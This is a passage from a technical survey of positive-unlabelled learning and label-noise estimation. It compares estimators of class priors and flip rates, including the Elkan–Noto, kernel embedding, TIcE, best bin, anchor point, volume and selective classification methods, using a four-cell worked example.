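The region in the second row consists of anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain. Papers call it an anchor set, a positive subdomain or a pure positive bin, with slightly different definitions.

The last column reflects the "no free lunch" result of Blanchard and colleagues, that no estimator of the maximal proportion converges at a fixed rate for all distributions. Adding a fifth cell to the four suggests why. If the new cell contained only positives, but only one positive in 100,000, its members would have q = 0.5 and c would be identifiable. But a sample of 10,000 people would probably include nobody from that cell, and the best estimate would then still be close to 0.45.

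A learner cannot test irreducibility with PU data. Blanchard and colleagues prove that any P and P₁ that differ have a unique decomposition in which the unknown part is irreducible, so a learner who assumes irreducibility will always find a solution, whether or not the assumption is true. The assumption has to be justified by knowledge of the subject and the features. A diabetes classifier probably has some certain positives if it uses blood sugar, but probably none if it uses only age and weight. If the highest-risk group by age and weight had only a 60% chance of diabetes, the maximal proportion would give a prevalence of 26% instead of 15.8%.

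### Averaging over the labelled items

Elkan and Noto's method is the simplest of the well-known estimators. Train a classifier g to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones, so that g(x) approximates q(x). Apply it to the labelled items in a validation set, and take the average of its outputs as the estimate of c. Dividing g by this estimate gives the classifier for the true label. Alternatively, each unlabelled item can enter a second round of training as part positive and part negative, with a positive weight of

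[(1 − c)/c] · [q(x)/(1 − q(x))]

This is the probability that an unlabelled item with features x is positive.

An example of the method uses 500 positives and 1,000 negatives drawn from two normal distributions, with 20% of the positives labelled. A validation set containing 20 labelled items gives an estimate of 0.1928 for the labelled fraction, close to the true 0.2.

The four cells give a much worse result. With q known exactly, the average over labelled items is

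(5 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.15 + 30 × 0.30 + 45 × 0.45) / 95 = 0.33

instead of 0.5. This implies a prevalence of 71%, and 135 positives among the 100 people in the fourth cell, a probability of 1.35.

The derivation goes wrong where Elkan and Noto write q(x) = c·P(y = 1 | x) and then set the last factor to 1 because x is the feature vector of a labelled item and labelled items are positive. A label shows only that this item is positive, and other items with the same features may not be. In the fourth cell, for example, all 45 labelled people are positive, but 10 of the 100 people in the cell are negative. The average actually equals c multiplied by the mean of η among positives, here 0.5 × 0.67. It equals c only if the features of every positive item make its class certain, which is the assumption of separable classes. In Elkan and Noto's illustration, the two clusters evidently overlapped so little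 that the difference hardly mattered.

Elkan and Noto also consider estimating with the largest output of g, max q, which needs only one region of certain positives. They reject it because it depends on a single item and so has a higher variance than an average over many items. Later methods keep the idea behind the maximum but make the estimate less sensitive to chance.

### Kernel embedding

Blanchard and colleagues' own estimator searches a large family of sets for the one with the smallest ratio of P to P₁, with a correction for sampling error. It converges to the maximal proportion whatever the distributions, but Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that a direct implementation is computationally infeasible. Their alternative tests candidate values of π by subtraction:

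1. Turn every item into a vector in a high-dimensional space, using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. Represent P and P₁ by the average vectors of their samples.
2. For a candidate π′, compute what would be left for the negatives, (P − π′·P₁)/(1 − π′), by performing the same subtraction on the average vectors.
3. Measure the distance from the result to the nearest vector that a genuine distribution could have. The candidates are the weighted averages of the sample points, with no negative weights, and finding the nearest one is a standard quadratic programme.
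4. Increase π′ until this distance starts to rise.

The distance is zero up to the maximal proportion. Beyond it, the subtraction removes more positives than there are people in some region, as in the fourth cell with 114 positives, and no distribution matches the remainder. With a finite sample, the point where the distance starts to rise is unclear, so Ramaswamy and colleagues look for where its slope crosses a threshold. The two versions of their method, KM1 and KM2, use different rules to set that threshold.

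They prove that the error shrinks as 1/√n if the kernel can represent a function that is at its lowest for practically all negatives and clearly higher on average for positives. This condition is a smoother version of requiring a region that contains only positives. On five of six standard data sets, the kernel methods did as well as or better than the alternatives.

### Decision trees

*Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) starts from the label frequency c, which under SCAR is the same in every part of the population. In any subset, the share of labelled items is therefore c times the share of positives. This makes the share of labelled items a lower bound on c, and it equals c if the subset contains only positives.

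Their algorithm, TIcE, uses a decision tree to find subsets with a high share of labels. It grows the tree on one part of the data and computes the bounds on another. Using the same data twice would bias the result upwards, because a subset chosen for its many labels is likely to have more of them than expected by chance. From each subset's share of labels TIcE subtracts a margin for sampling error,

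√(c(1 − c)(1 − δ) / (δT))

where T is the number of items in the subset and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The highest bound becomes the estimate of c. The algorithm averages this over five divisions of the data, and then runs again with the first estimate of c in the margin in place of an initial 0.5.

The margin is wide, especially for small subsets. At δ = 0.025, the setting for large data sets, a subset of 1,000 people with 450 labels gives a bound of 0.35, while a subset of 25,000 with the same share of labels gives 0.43. Taking the highest of many bounds raises the estimate, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. Bekker and Davis accept this because they want a close estimate, and in their experiments the highest bound did at least as well as the bound from the single most promising subset.

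They compared eight methods on 11 data sets, labelling between 10% and 90% of the positives. The mean absolute error in the class prior was 0.09 for TIcE, 0.10 for KM2 and 0.27 for Elkan and Noto's method. KM2 ranked best on average but occasionally made large errors, typically when labels were scarce. The standard deviation of its errors was 0.13, against 0.06 for TIcE. TIcE was also about 60 times faster per item than the kernel methods. Its average error of nine percentage points is still considerable. If the true prevalence is 15.8%, overestimating it by that much turns a label frequency of 0.72 into an estimate of 0.46.

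### Best bin estimation

Decision trees and kernels work poorly on images and text, where each item has thousands of features. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, reduce the features to a single score first. They train a classifier, which can be a neural network, to tell labelled positives from unlabelled items, and score held-out items of both kinds. For each threshold they then divide the share of unlabelled items above it by the share of positives above it. If the unlabelled items represent the whole population, this ratio equals

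π + (1 − π) · (share of negatives above the threshold) / (share of positives above the threshold)

The ratio is never below π, and it equals π if no negatives score above the threshold. In the four-cell example, a threshold that admits only the fourth cell gives a ratio of 0.25/0.474, or 0.53. Admitting the third cell as well raises it to 0.63.

In a finite sample, the lowest ratio may occur by chance at a threshold that very few items exceed. Garg and colleagues therefore choose the threshold that minimises the ratio plus an error margin, and report the ratio at that threshold. With 2,000 held-out items of each kind and 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.06 divided by the share of positives above the threshold. The margin is 0.13 if nearly half of the positives score above the threshold, and 0.6 if a tenth do. A high threshold excludes negatives but leaves few positives to count, so the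 method balances bias against variance.

The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, since only their order matters. Garg and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as 1/√n when there is a threshold that some positives exceed and no negatives do. Without one, the estimate can be too high by the second term in the formula. They report that classifiers often produce a top bin that is reasonably large and pure, and that their method beat earlier ones on image and text data. However, they needed the true labels to check the bin's purity, and a user with only PU data doesn't have them.

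*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses the method. The only condition it gives for the smallest ratio to recover the proportion exactly is that some positives remain above the threshold. Exact recovery also requires that no negatives remain above it.

### When no positives are certain

All these later methods estimate the maximal proportion, so with unlimited data from the four cells they would agree on a prevalence of 0.53 whether or not it was correct. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, propose a more general condition that also covers several cases where irreducibility fails. Their algorithm resamples the data so that it can use an existing estimator designed for the irreducible case, and it improved on the baseline methods in their experiments.

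Any such condition must supply the missing number in some other way. Since π* = π/max η, knowing π amounts to knowing the highest value of η. If a specialist could say that 90% of the people in the fourth cell are positive, multiplying 0.53 by 0.9 would give the true prevalence of 0.475.

Some comparisons between populations don't need this number. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2026), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, consider a disease that becomes more common between the collection of the training data and the use of the classifier, as in an epidemic. The features of sick and healthy people stay the same, but the prevalence changes from π to a new value, π_new. Subtracting P₁ from each population's distribution gives

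P − P₁ = (1 − π)·(P₀ − P₁) and P_new − P₁ = (1 − π_new)·(P₀ − P₁)

The two differences have the same shape, and the ratio of their sizes is (1 − π_new)/(1 − π). PU data from the first population and unlabelled data from the second therefore determine the factor by which the healthy share has fallen, even if neither prevalence is identifiable. Mielniczuk and colleagues need π to calculate π_new, and in their experiments they estimate π with KM2. If the true prevalence rises from 0.2 to 0.8 but KM2 estimates the first prevalence as 0.3, the estimate of the second is 1 − 0.25 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.825.

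### Learning without the class prior

One can also ask how good a classifier could be if π remained unknown. Let F be the share of the population that a classifier flags as positive and M the share of true positives that it misses. Its error rate is

F + 2π·M − π

PU data give estimates of both F and M, and the final −π term is the same for every classifier. The class prior π therefore only sets how much a missed positive counts relative to a flag. In the four cells, a rule that flags the third and fourth has F = 0.5 and M = 0.21, while a rule that flags only the fourth has F = 0.25 and M = 0.53. The first rule has the lower error if π is above 0.40, and the second does if π is below 0.40. The labels are consistent with both cases, so they don't determine which rule is better.

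Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, work out what a learner can guarantee without knowing the prior π. They assume two separate samples. If some classifier under consideration makes no errors, the learner can do without π by choosing, among the classifiers that flag every labelled positive, the one that flags the fewest unlabelled items. The numbers of positives and unlabelled items it needs to reach an error of ε both grow roughly as d/ε, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. Earlier work had proved that this many are enough, and Mansouri and Ben-David prove that nearly as many positives are necessary.

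If every classifier in the class makes some errors, not knowing π has a cost that more data cannot remove. A learner can get arbitrarily close to the error of the best classifier multiplied by

max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π)

and no learner can guarantee less. The proof imagines a population in which everyone has the same features and π is either 0.2 or 0.8. The labelled and unlabelled samples look identical in both cases. The learner has to call everyone positive or everyone negative, and whichever it chooses, in one of the two cases it is wrong about 80% of people when it could have been wrong about 20%. The factor there is 4. It is close to 1 when the classes are of similar size, and for diabetes, at 15.8%, it is 5.3. To achieve the bound, Mansouri and Ben-David minimise F + M, which amounts to assuming that π is one half.

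### Choosing between models

The same formula applies when choosing between trained models. Wang and colleagues note that many published PU algorithms use a validation set with known negatives to set their parameters or decide when to stop training. Users with only PU data have no such set, so they may not be able to match the published results. Wang and colleagues examine two substitutes. Proxy accuracy, which is 2π·(1 − M) + (1 − F), ranks models by the error rate above and requires a value for π. Proxy AUC treats the unlabelled items as negatives and doesn't require π, because the positives among those items don't change the expected order of models by AUC.

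A wrong estimate of π can therefore harm both training and the later selection of a classifier by proxy accuracy. With π′ = 0.38, proxy accuracy would be higher for the rule that flags only the fourth cell, although flagging the third cell as well gives fewer errors.

Wang and colleagues found that no algorithm in their benchmark was best on every data set and measure, and that some early, simple methods did well. They recommend choosing the algorithm case by case and basing the selection criterion on the measure that matters in use.

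## Two-sided flips: conditions for one answer, and which answer training selects

In PU data, the labelled items are a clean sample of the positives, so the learner only has to estimate what share of the population is positive. When labels flip in both directions, neither class has a clean sample. Blanchard and colleagues show that this problem can still be split into two PU-type problems.

### Two mixture problems

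Write P̃₁ for the distribution of features among the recorded 1s and P̃₀ for their distribution among the recorded 0s. As before, s₁ is the share of recorded 1s that are really 0s, and s₀ is the share of recorded 0s that are really 1s. Then

P̃₁ = (1 − s₁)·P₁ + s₁·P₀ and P̃₀ = (1 − s₀)·P₀ + s₀·P₁

Mixture proportion estimation needs a sample of one of the components, and here both components are unknown. But we can solve the second equation for P₀ and substitute the result into the first, which removes P₀:

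P̃₁ = (1 − m₁)·P₁ + m₁·P̃₀, where m₁ = s₁/(1 − s₀)

Doing the same for the other class gives

P̃₀ = (1 − m₀)·P₀ + m₀·P̃₁, where m₀ = s₀/(1 − s₁)

Each of these equations has one unknown distribution and two that we have samples from. In the equation for P̃₁, the recorded 1s serve as the unlabelled sample in PU learning, and the recorded 0s as the labelled positives. Kernel embedding or best bin estimation can therefore estimate m₁, and running either method again with the samples swapped can estimate m₀.

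With 100 people in each of the four cells, there are 16, 28, 46 and 64 recorded 1s, or 154 in total, and 84, 72, 54 and 36 recorded 0s. The true flip rates give m₁ = 0.177. To recover the distribution of true positives, we would subtract 0.177 × 154 = 27.3 people from the recorded 1s, divided among the cells in the same proportions as the recorded 0s. This leaves 6.7, 20, 40 and 60 people, proportional to the true probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

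But the data give no reason to stop at 27.3. We can keep subtracting until we have removed 46.9 people and the first cell is empty. This is the maximal proportion, and it gives m₁ = 0.304. On the other side, subtracting empties the fourth cell at m₀ = 0.352, while the true value is 0.268.

### From proportions to flip rates

Two steps convert the proportions back to flip rates. First,

s₁ = m₁·(1 − m₀)/(1 − m₀·m₁) and s₀ = m₀·(1 − m₁)/(1 − m₀·m₁)

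Second, let ρ be the share of recorded 1s in the population. Bayes' rule gives the prevalence and the flip rates:

π = (1 − s₁)·ρ + s₀·(1 − ρ), a = s₁·ρ/(1 − π), b = (1 − s₁)·ρ/π

In the example, ρ is 0.385. The maximal proportions give s₁ = 0.221, s₀ = 0.274 and π = 0.469, and therefore a = 0.16 and b = 0.64, which are the smallest and largest values of q. The maximal proportions always give a = min q and b = max q.

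The flip rates can therefore be read off an estimate of q without the mixtures, but there are two reasons to use the mixtures. First, q sometimes has no useful meaning. In the neutron detector data, the experimenters decided how many particles of each kind to collect, so the share of recorded 1s reflects their choice, while s₀ and s₁ still describe how impure the two samples are. Second, as in PU learning, counting items over whole regions is less sensitive to chance than taking an extreme value.

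Blanchard and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their mixture estimator trains a classifier on the recorded labels and ranks held-out items by score. For each threshold, it divides the share of recorded 1s below the threshold by the share of recorded 0s below it, allowing for sampling error, and takes the smallest ratio as m₁. The alternative used the 1st and 99th percentiles of the estimated q. In four tests on simulated waveforms and handwritten digits, the mixture estimates of s₀ and s₁ were off by 1.4 percentage points on average, and the percentile estimates by 8.5. On the detector data, the mixture estimates of contamination were 1% for the gamma-ray sample and 6.4% for the neutron sample. This is the expected order, since stray neutrons are rarer than stray gamma rays. The percentile method gave the opposite order. Other researchers had reported better results from the highest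 and lowest values of q with different classifiers, so the size of the gap between the methods may depend on the classifier.

### The two conditions

Blanchard and colleagues prove that two conditions make the solution unique. The first is s₀ + s₁ < 1, which they describe as most labels being correct on average. It is equivalent to a < b and rules out the mirror solutions, but it allows one kind of label to be wrong more than half the time. For example, more than half of the doctors' diagnoses of depression are wrong, but only about 15% of the patients without a diagnosis are depressed, so s₀ + s₁ is about 0.7.

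The other condition is mutual irreducibility. PU learning requires irreducibility in one direction, but here it must hold in both. This means the class posterior η must come arbitrarily close to 1 for some inputs and to 0 for others.

These conditions are enough because they make both maximal proportions correct. The maximal m₁ is the true one if P₁ contains no share of P̃₀. If P₁ did contain a share of P̃₀, it would also contain a share of P₀, since P̃₀ is partly made of P₀, and mutual irreducibility excludes that. The same argument works for m₀.

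In the earlier example of two normal distributions, where the negatives are more spread out than the positives, only one direction fails. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.7, the largest q is 0.58 if the means are two units apart, and this would be the estimate of b. If the means are four units apart, the estimate is 0.68. The estimate of a is correct in both cases, since some inputs are almost certainly negative.

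In co-training, the assumption that label flips depend only on the true class can hold by design. Each item has two descriptions, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it, and the two are independent given the true class. A weak classifier labels the items using only the first description. Given the true class, its mistakes are therefore independent of the second description, so the assumption holds for a classifier trained on that description. The original analysis of co-training required each description to determine the class with certainty, but Blanchard and colleagues need only mutual irreducibility.

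### Why a general method has no other choice

Mutual irreducibility might seem to be just one convenient assumption among many. Blanchard and colleagues answer this with a theorem about rules that take two observed distributions and return two true distributions together with the contamination shares. They ask such a rule to meet four requirements:

- **Universality.** The rule gives an answer for every pair of observed distributions that differ.
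- **Symmetry.** Exchanging the two observed distributions exchanges the two answers.
- **Continuity.** If the true classes stay the same and the contamination changes slightly, the contamination shares that the rule returns do not jump.
- **Stability.** If the rule ever returns a certain pair of distributions as the true classes, it returns the same pair after someone mixes a little of each into the other.

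The only rule that meets all four is the one that returns the mutually irreducible solution.

Taking every label at face value satisfies the first three requirements but fails stability. If someone contaminates two classes a little, this rule returns the contaminated versions as the true ones. Another rule would treat contamination in whole steps of, say, ten percentage points as part of the classes and report only the remainder as contamination. It fails continuity because its answer jumps whenever the contamination crosses a step. A rule that assumes normal distributions can return classes that are not mutually irreducible, but it fails universality because it gives no answer for data of any other shape.

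The theorem restricts methods and gives no reason to think that the classes in a particular data set are mutually irreducible. In the four-cell example they aren't, because every cell contains both positives and negatives, so no rule that meets the four requirements can return the true flip rates. Recovering them in such a case means giving up one of the requirements, most naturally universality, or using information beyond the biased labels.

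### Maximal denoising

Blanchard and colleagues call the mutually irreducible solution maximal denoising, because it has the largest s₀ + s₁ of all solutions with a′ < b′. It also makes the two true classes as different as possible. Subtracting one mixture equation from the other gives

P₁ − P₀ = (P̃₁ − P̃₀)/(1 − s₀ − s₁)

so the more contamination a solution assumes, the further apart it places the classes. A common measure of that distance is total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the example it is 0.35 between the recorded classes, 0.55 between the true classes and 0.69 between the classes that maximal denoising returns.

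The size of the error depends on how certain the most clear-cut inputs are. If a* and b* are the flip rates that the method returns, the observation equation gives

a* = a + (b − a)·min η and b* = a + (b − a)·max η

With a = 0.1, b = 0.7 and η between 0.1 and 0.9, these are 0.16 and 0.64. The method would estimate that 25% of the labels are wrong, when the true figure is 19.5%. Its classifier is also overconfident. A clinic that used it to follow up everyone with more than a 5% chance of being ill would follow up no one in the first cell, although a tenth of its members are ill.

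The returned classifier does not depend on the true flip rates. If every label in the example were correct, q would equal η, and the method would still report flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9 and return the same probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.625 and 1. The method cannot distinguish real uncertainty about an item's class from errors in the labels, so it attributes as much of the uncertainty to errors as the data allow.

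### Trainable noise layers

Neural-network researchers trained the flip rates along with the classifier rather than analysing which solutions exist. Sukhbaatar and colleagues did this for image classification in *Training Convolutional Networks* (2014). They added a noise layer after the network's output to convert predictions of the true label into predictions of the recorded one, and estimated the layer's parameters during ordinary training. With two classes, the layer computes a′ + (b′ − a′)·f(x).

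Goldberger and Ben-Reuven (2017), in *Training Deep Neural-Networks Using a Noise Adaptation Layer*, derived a similar layer from an older statistical method, expectation–maximisation (EM). EM treats the true label as a hidden variable. It uses the current model to calculate how likely each item is to be a true 1, given its features and recorded label, then refits the classifier and the flip rates to these probabilities, and repeats. For example, if f(x) = 0.6, a′ = 0.1 and b′ = 0.7, an item with a recorded 1 has a probability of 0.42/(0.42 + 0.04), or 91%, of being a true 1. Their layer maximises the same likelihood by gradient descent, so the whole model can train in one run. They reported better classification than with earlier methods, but this does not confirm the flip rates, because several wrong solutions in the four-cell example classify every cell as the true solution does.

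Since every solution has the same loss, the result of joint training depends on where it starts. If r is the implied probability of a recorded 1, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to r is

(r − q)/(r·(1 − r))

This is zero for every input when r = q. The gradients for the classifier and the flip rates are therefore both zero at any solution, so training stops at the first one it reaches.

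The effect of the starting point is easiest to see if the classifier learns much faster than the noise layer. Suppose training in the four-cell example starts at a′ = 0.05 and b′ = 0.8, which lies inside the rectangle of solutions. The classifier fits its probabilities to these noise rates, reaching about 0.15, 0.31, 0.55 and 0.79, and the noise rates never move. They also stay put if training starts at a′ = 0 and b′ = 1, which gives a model that treats every label as correct. If training starts outside the rectangle, at a′ = 0.3 and b′ = 0.6, no classifier can fit the first, second and fourth cells, and the misfit pushes the noise rates to the nearest corner, a′ = 0.16 and b′ = 0.64. When the layer and the classifier learn at similar speeds, the end point also depends on their learning rates.

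A large network trained on a finite sample also tends to treat the labels as correct, because it can memorise them. Its training loss then falls to zero if r equals 1 for every recorded 1 and 0 for every recorded 0, which is possible only when a′ = 0 and b′ = 1.

### Anchor points

The main alternative was to estimate the flip rates first and then keep them fixed. Forward correction usually relied on anchor points for this. Since an anchor point's true class is certain, the distribution of its recorded label gives the flip rates for that class directly. The procedure has three steps:

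1. Train a classifier to predict the recorded label.
2. For each class, find the input with the highest predicted probability of that label, or one slightly below the highest, such as the 97th percentile, to reduce the influence of outliers.
3. Read off the predicted probabilities of all the labels at that input.

With two classes, this means setting a = min q and b = max q, the maximal-denoising solution. *Dual T* (2020) notes that the search for anchor points has a theoretical guarantee only for two classes, though it often worked in practice with more.

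In deep networks, the errors of the first step turned out to be a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues tested several estimators in their paper on total variation regularisation, measuring the total variation distance between the true and estimated flip rates for each class, averaged over the classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they changed half of the labels at random. Anchor-point estimation had an error of 0.48, while assuming that all the labels were correct would have given 0.50. When 40% of each class's labels flipped to one particular other class, the two errors were 0.39 and 0.40. The networks were so overconfident about the recorded labels that the estimates showed almost no flipping.

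*Dual T* is designed to avoid this problem. It takes probabilities from the inputs the network is most confident about, as above, but then multiplies them by a second table, made by counting how often each predicted label occurs with each recorded label. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this reduced the errors from 0.48 to 0.03 and from 0.39 to 0.19.

But the correction can do harm when the network is not overconfident. Suppose we know q exactly in the four-cell example. The predicted label is then 1 only in the fourth cell, where 64% of the recorded labels are 1, compared with 30% in the other three cells. The method would estimate b as 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.52 and a as 0.16 × 0.64 + 0.84 × 0.30 = 0.35. This pair is outside the rectangle of solutions.

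### Total variation and volume

In 2021 two groups returned to joint training and added a term to the loss that singles out one solution. Zhang and colleagues started from the fact that a round of random flips always brings two predictions closer together, or at least never moves them apart. The solution whose predictions differ most should therefore be the one with no flips left in the classifier. Their method minimises

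cross-entropy − γ × (average total variation distance between the predictions for two random inputs)

with γ = 0.1. With two classes, that distance is just |f(x₁) − f(x₂)|. Every solution has f = (q − a′)/(b′ − a′), so the average difference is largest when b′ − a′ is smallest. They prove that the constrained version of the method, which maximises the distance among models that fit the recorded labels perfectly, converges to the true flip rates if the data contain anchor points for every class.

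Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, took a geometric view. With three classes, the probabilities of the recorded labels for any input are a point inside a triangle, whose corners are the label distributions for the three true classes. Many triangles enclose all the points, and their method looks for the smallest. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ·log det T

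where T is the table of flip rates, its determinant measures the volume of the triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and λ is 0.0001. With two classes, the triangle becomes a line segment from a′ to b′, and the determinant is b′ − a′. The shortest segment that contains every value of q runs from min q to max q.

So with two classes, both regularisers lead to the same solution as anchor points and maximal denoising. The table compares this solution with two others from the four-cell example.

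| Quantity | a′ = 0, b′ = 1 | a′ = 0.1, b′ = 0.7 (true) | a′ = 0.16, b′ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss on recorded labels | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| Contamination, s₀ + s₁ | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Total variation distance between the classes | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Average difference between two predictions | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| log(b′ − a′) | 0 | −0.51 | −0.73 |

On every measure that distinguishes the solutions, the true one lies between the other two. A stronger regulariser would not help. Both proofs assume that the model fits the recorded labels exactly, but in practice training minimises a weighted sum of the fitting loss and the added term. At the corner of the rectangle, reducing b′ − a′ slightly further barely worsens the fit but still improves the added term, so the optimum lies slightly beyond the corner, where the assumed noise is greater than the maximum consistent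 with the data.

With more than two classes, volume minimisation does not need anchor points, only class probabilities that Li and colleagues call sufficiently scattered. With three classes, each input's true class probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle with one corner for each class. The points must surround the circle that touches all three sides, but they need not reach the corners. This still requires, for each class, some inputs that definitely do not belong to it. With two classes, the condition is the same as having anchor points for both.

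Zhang and colleagues' gradient-based version cut the error on CIFAR-10 to 0.03 for random flips and 0.02 for flips to one other class. In the latter case, classification accuracy was 90%, compared with 65% for forward correction with anchor points. The results were worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes: with 40% of labels flipped to one other class, the error was 0.38, almost as large as the 0.40 from assuming the labels were correct. A second version, which updated the flip rates from running counts of predicted and recorded labels, reduced this to 0.29 but had an error of 0.22 on CIFAR-100 even when no labels had been flipped.

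Li and colleagues tested their method, volume minimisation, on CIFAR-100 with 45% of each class's labels flipped to one other class. Its relative error was about 0.25, compared with about 0.75 for earlier methods and the 0.9 that would result from assuming every label is correct. They also tested performance without anchor points by removing the 10% of images in each CIFAR-10 class that a classifier found most clear-cut. With the same flips, the accuracy of volume minimisation fell from 89% to 84%, while the accuracy of forward correction with anchor points fell from 77% to 54%.

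The starting point still mattered in practice with both regularisers. Both groups' gradient-based methods started from a table in which half of each class's labels are correct, and Zhang and colleagues say that a better starting point might improve their results.

### Selective classification

The most recent estimator, from September 2026, goes back to estimating the flip rates separately. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, replace the single anchor point with a group of inputs and count the group's recorded labels. The name comes from classifiers that may decline to classify an item. Here the classifier accepts only those items that it can assign to one chosen class with few errors. Their first algorithm works as follows:

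1. Divide the data in two. On the first half, train a classifier to tell items with recorded label j from all others.
2. Rank the items in the second half by score, and consider accepting the top k, for every k above a set minimum.
3. Choose the k for which the share of accepted items with recorded label j is highest.
4. Use the frequencies of the recorded labels among the accepted items as the flip rates for class j.

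Best bin estimation applies much the same idea to positive-unlabelled data. The second algorithm replaces the ranking with a series of classifiers, each trained with a different penalty for rejecting an item, and chooses among them in the same way.

For two classes and a group chosen before counting, the bound on the error is

[2/(b − a)]·(R + ε) + √(2·log(2/δ)/k)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the estimate of b, R is the smallest share of true negatives in any group of the required size, and ε is the amount by which the share of recorded 0s in the chosen group exceeds the lowest possible. With 1,000 accepted items and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.086. It shrinks as more data become available, and ε should shrink too as the classifier improves.

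R may not shrink. If there are no anchor points, some negatives remain in even the best group, and de Juan and colleagues describe the resulting bias as unavoidable. With two classes, the bias is exactly (b − a)·R. In the four-cell example, the best group is the fourth cell, where R is 0.1, so the estimate of b approaches 0.64 instead of 0.70. The bound on the bias is 0.33, over five times the actual 0.06. Requiring a larger group increases the bias. If the algorithm had to accept half of the population, it would include the third cell and estimate b as 0.55.

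To choose the minimum group size, de Juan and colleagues suggest plotting the share of label j against the number of accepted items. The share fluctuates at first, then settles on a plateau, and falls once the group starts to include other classes. They recommend the largest group on the plateau. The four-cell example would have a clear plateau at 0.64, so a plateau shows that the group's composition is steady but not that the group is pure.

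The main theoretical advantage over anchor points is that the new bound shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the number of features. The error in estimating a probability at a single point shrinks, at best, like n^(−α/(2α + d)), where d is the number of features and α measures how smooth the function is. With ten features and α = 1, halving that error takes 4,096 times as much data. Halving the new bound takes four times as much, because it shrinks with the square root of n.

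The guarantees for the two algorithms are weaker than this formula suggests. The first algorithm uses the same items to choose the group and to count its labels, so its bound has 1,000 under the square root instead of 2. With 30,000 items in the second half of the data, that term alone exceeds 1 unless the algorithm accepts more than 17,000 of them. The second algorithm compares only a few classifiers, so its bound is much tighter. With 20 costs and 1,000 accepted items, the corresponding term is 0.12.

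The measured errors are far smaller than the bounds. De Juan and colleagues flipped labels in four standard data sets and averaged the error over all entries in the table of flip rates. On a set of letters in 26 classes, with 20% of labels flipped at random, both algorithms had an error of about 0.005 when they used random forests, compared with 0.044 for anchor points. Assuming correct labels would have given 0.015, so anchor points did worse than no correction. On handwritten digits, the second algorithm reduced the error from 0.010 to 0.004. On a small set of satellite images with a linear classifier, none of the methods did better than assuming correct labels.

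When 45% of labels flipped to one other class, the first algorithm had a larger error than anchor points on both CIFAR-10 and the digits, while the second, using neural networks, halved the anchor-point error on both. The second algorithm is slower because it trains a classifier for every combination of class and cost. In a timing test on the letters, it trained 520 classifiers and took up to 43 times as long as the first, though still only a few minutes. Images of letters and digits mostly leave little doubt about the true class, so these tests measure how well the algorithms handle sampling error and imperfect classifiers, but provide little evidence about the bias that arises when no input's class is certain.

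As a benchmark, de Juan and colleagues also trained together a classifier and a table of flip rates, the approach behind the noise layers of 2014 and 2017. They used features from a network trained on correct labels and started the table at the true flip rates. From that starting point, the error was very small and fell steadily as the sample grew.

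## Labelling probabilities that vary with the features

In the diabetes survey, the share of true cases with a diagnosis rose with age, which a single label frequency c cannot describe. The natural extension is to replace c with a function e(x), the propensity, which is the probability that a true positive with features x carries a label:

q(x) = e(x)·η(x)

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* introduced this setting as "selected at random", or SAR. Labelling may depend on the features, but positives with the same features have the same chance of a label, and negatives still never get one. The labelling probability is now unknown for every x, rather than being a single unknown number as it was under SCAR.

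### Rescaling and exchanging the factors

For any x, every η′(x) from q(x) to 1 fits the labels if e′(x) = q(x)/η′(x), and the choice at one input does not restrict the choice at another. Suppose the people at highest risk in the four-cell population see doctors least, and the propensities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Then q is 0.09, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.27. The table shows a few of the solutions.

| Solution | η′, cells 1 to 4 | e′, cells 1 to 4 | Prevalence |
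|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Rescaled | 0.11, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.81, 0.63, 0.45, 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Exchanged | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60 |
| e′ = 1 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.30, 0.27 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.22 |
| η′ = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.30, 0.27 | 1 |

Weng and Engelhard (2026) single out the second and third rows in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*. Multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged, and so does swapping the two factors. The fourth row is the trivial solution, which treats the labels as correct. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that this solution is always valid.

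All solutions rank the inputs in the same order when the flip rates are constant, but not when they vary with the features. The exchanged solution reverses the true order, which lowers the AUC against the true labels from 0.84 to 0.16. Ranking people by q puts the third cell above the fourth and has an AUC of 0.76. A clinic with 50 appointments can therefore no longer rely on the biased labels to choose the right 50 people.

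Assuming SCAR anyway would not be safe. The smallest constant labelling probability that fits is c′ = 0.30, which gives a prevalence of 72.5% and makes everyone in the third cell positive.

### Weighting by a known propensity

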